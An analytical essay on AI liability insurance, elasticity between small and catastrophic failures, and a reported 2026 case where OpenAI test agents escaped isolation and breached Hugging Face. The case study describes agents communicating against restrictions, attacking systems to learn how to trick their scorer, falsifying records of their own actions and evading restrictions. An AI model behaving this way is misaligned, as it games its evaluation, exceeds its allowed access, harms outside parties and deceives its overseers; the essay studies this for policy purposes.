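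Other precautions prevent only foreseeable accidents. A filter can stop a chatbot from giving a customer dangerous medical advice, for example, without changing what the model would do if it had a chance to avoid being shut down. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, suggested to Weil that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible without getting caught, with few small accidents in between. Weil replied that some dangerous systems would fail, and that others would have such short-sighted goals that getting caught wouldn't deter them. He added that even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different version of it probably would, so its developer would still have a reason to be careful. But he said he didn't know how closely the worst failures were related to near misses.

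### Two developers with the same premium

Developers A and B each hold a policy with a $2bn limit and no deductible. The figures are again invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $1bn accident | 1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of a $5bn accident | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Yearly chance of a $1tn accident | 0% | 0.05% |
| Expected claims per year | $20m | $20m |
| Expected harm per year | $35m | $533m |

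The insurer pays $2bn whether an accident causes $5bn or $1tn in damage, so it charges both developers the same premium, even though developer B's expected harm is fifteen times the other's.

B can choose between two sets of precautions. One halves the chance of the $1bn and $5bn accidents but does not change the chance of the catastrophe. The other halves the chance of each of the three.

| | Halves ordinary accidents only | Halves every accident |
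|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0 | 1 |
| B's saving on its premium per year | $9.5m | $10m |
| Reduction in expected harm per year | $16m | $266m |

The second set is worth $250m a year more to the public, but it lowers B's premium by only another $0.5m. It would also reduce B's expected loss of its own assets by about $2.5m a year if B had $10bn to lose, and by $50m if B had $200bn. If B had few assets, it would therefore choose the first set unless the second cost almost nothing extra.

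A perfect overlap would not solve the problem either. If the second set were the only one available, B would buy it to lower its premium, but only if it cost little more than $10m a year, plus whatever B saved on its own assets. The public would also benefit from any precautions B took to lower its premium, but the premium would still be too small to make B take all the care its risk calls for.

### Fewer warnings, same danger

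Making small accidents expensive could also backfire. A developer might retrain its model to stop making the particular mistakes that led to claims without fixing the underlying fault. Its premium would then fall, and there would be fewer small accidents that might alert the public to the danger. Weil told AXRP he worries that developers might fix every case that courts could compensate without solving the catastrophic risk.

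His formula addresses this by weighting punitive damages by the elasticity, so small accidents unrelated to the tail count for little. This is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate the elasticity. The weighting also helps only where courts award punitive damages, and ordinary liability premiums include no such adjustment.

A developer could also keep accidents quiet instead of preventing them. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that cites NBC News, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are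 cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for not publishing the rest, such as that they harmed nobody. But an incident that outsiders never hear about cannot lead to a lawsuit, and it affects the premium only if the policy requires the developer to tell its insurer.

### What failed at OpenAI, and whom it hurt

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best real test so far of whether precautions against insurable losses also reduce uninsurable ones. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it did not intend to release. It had turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products to see the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation to keep the agents inside the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the isolation failed and agents compromised part of Hugging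 Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

The agents were also supposed to be unable to communicate with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

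OpenAI's staff missed chances to stop this. In late June a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity. They traced it to the same kind of test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. They found more serious signs in early July, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI connected its agents with the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

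Weak containment and slow monitoring are both on Weil's list, and he cites the breach as an example of the overlap. The breach supports him here, since a more dangerous model in the same test would have faced the same weak isolation and slow response. But it also shows how a developer can protect its customers without reducing a larger danger. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the test. The research environment lacked those safeguards, so an insurer that judged OpenAI by its public products would have given it credit for precautions that did nothing to prevent this breach.

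The known damage was modest for an attack of this kind. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. SGGP reports that the company confirmed the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also misused a few accounts on other companies' services, though OpenAI found no evidence that they had damaged the systems of the provider they used most.

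### What anyone could claim

Hugging Face could seek the cost of investigating and repairing the breach, and perhaps lost business. Its customers could sue if they could show that the exposure of their data caused them a loss. OpenAI would find it hard to blame the agents, because a California law passed in 2025 bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

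Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The company has since joined an OpenAI programme that gives trusted organisations access to AI for cyber defence. This complicates Weil's proposal because punitive damages for a near miss require the victim to sue, and a victim that does business with the developer may prefer not to.

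The two lawsuits over the breach that had become public by mid-November came from a nonprofit and the state of California, not from Hugging Face. The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in September under California's Unfair Competition Law and asked for a court order against unauthorised access to other people's computers. The suit by Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, adds a claim of public nuisance. He wants court orders, the return of money or profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)).

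If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $3.5m. A liability policy pays damages, and most of what the state seeks is not damages, so an insurer might owe little even if OpenAI lost. No insurance payment for the breach seems to have become public. A Wall Street Journal article on the shortage of AI insurance, carried by Hindustan Times, mentions rogue agents that hacked websites but no payout.

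### What a premium or a punitive award would have charged for

Suppose the breach cost Hugging Face $20m. Under the policy in the first section, with its $100m deductible, the insurer would have paid nothing, but its premium would have reflected the chance that the next escape would do much more harm. If the insurer expected one escape a year and thought one in 50 would use up the $2bn limit, it would expect to pay $40m a year. A developer that halved its escapes would then save $20m a year, which would probably pay for better monitoring.

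But a premium based on revenue or users would not have reflected the danger, because the prototype had no customers. An inspector with access to OpenAI's research systems might have noticed that staff could let a test continue after an alert. Requiring staff to stop the test would have caused OpenAI some delay and cost very little money.

A punitive award would have been based on the catastrophe that the test could have caused. If experts put the chance of a $1tn disaster at one in 10,000, the expected harm would be $100m. Hugging Face would receive most of that if it had suffered most of the harm that courts could compensate.

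The experts would probably disagree about the odds. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and that some worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. But according to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious.

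The two sides would also disagree about the elasticity, meaning how much precautions against insurable losses also reduce uninsurable ones. Better isolation would have prevented the breach and reduced the danger from escaped agents, but not the danger of a criminal using a released model to build a weapon. If most of the tail risk came from that kind of misuse, the breach would be weak evidence about it, and OpenAI could argue for a small award. Under current law, the victim would also need to show malice or recklessness. The missed warnings would help to show this, and *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the state has already described the hack as "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint.

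### What OpenAI changed without either

OpenAI disabled the test in July and stopped all training and use of the prototype. It began rebuilding the isolation of its research systems in several independent layers, so that one failure would not let an agent out. It also extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. A severe alert now summons staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

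Bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits or regulation probably played a part, so a developer evidently doesn't need a premium to take precautions that also protect against larger accidents. But the changes came after the damage, even though agents had already been getting around their restrictions in May. A compulsory policy might have led to some of the changes sooner. It is also hard to say how well the changes work, because METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs.

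### Data that could settle the question

A developer could estimate the elasticity by counting minor and severe failures before and after introducing a precaution. If minor failures fell from 1,000 to 500 per million test runs and severe ones from 20 to 18, the reductions would be 50% and 10%, giving an elasticity of 0.2. But a count of 20 often varies by four or five by chance, so the developer would need about 100 times as many runs to be reasonably sure that severe failures had fallen at all.

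OpenAI has data that could be used for something like this, because it has reviewed millions of its past runs. In one training run that contributed to the prototype, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. An insurer that only counted incidents would have missed this change. The example is a good reason to record severity as well as frequency, though it comes from one run at one company and shows how failures changed during training, not how they responded to a precaution.

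Controlled experiments would be more informative. OpenAI's comparison of agents with and without its product safeguards measured attacks on outside systems. If OpenAI had also measured minor cheating, it could have calculated an elasticity for those safeguards. Researchers could also build simulated environments where an agent that has broken one rule gets the chance to break a more important one, then test whether each precaution makes agents stop earlier.

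Investigations of real incidents could supply the remaining evidence on whether precautions against small failures also prevent large ones. METR wants independent researchers to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause of the misbehaviour (The Decoder). A fix has a high elasticity if it removes a cause shared by small and large failures, and a low one if it only blocks a single route. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so an insurer could wait for one after a serious incident but not before every renewal.

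None of this would measure a catastrophe directly, so insurers would have to assume that whatever prevents severe failures in tests also prevents failures thousands of times larger. That assumption seems reasonable for escaped agents, whose damage depends partly on what they happen to reach. It is much less reliable for misuse of a released model, where the worst outcomes depend on what a few determined people want to do with it.
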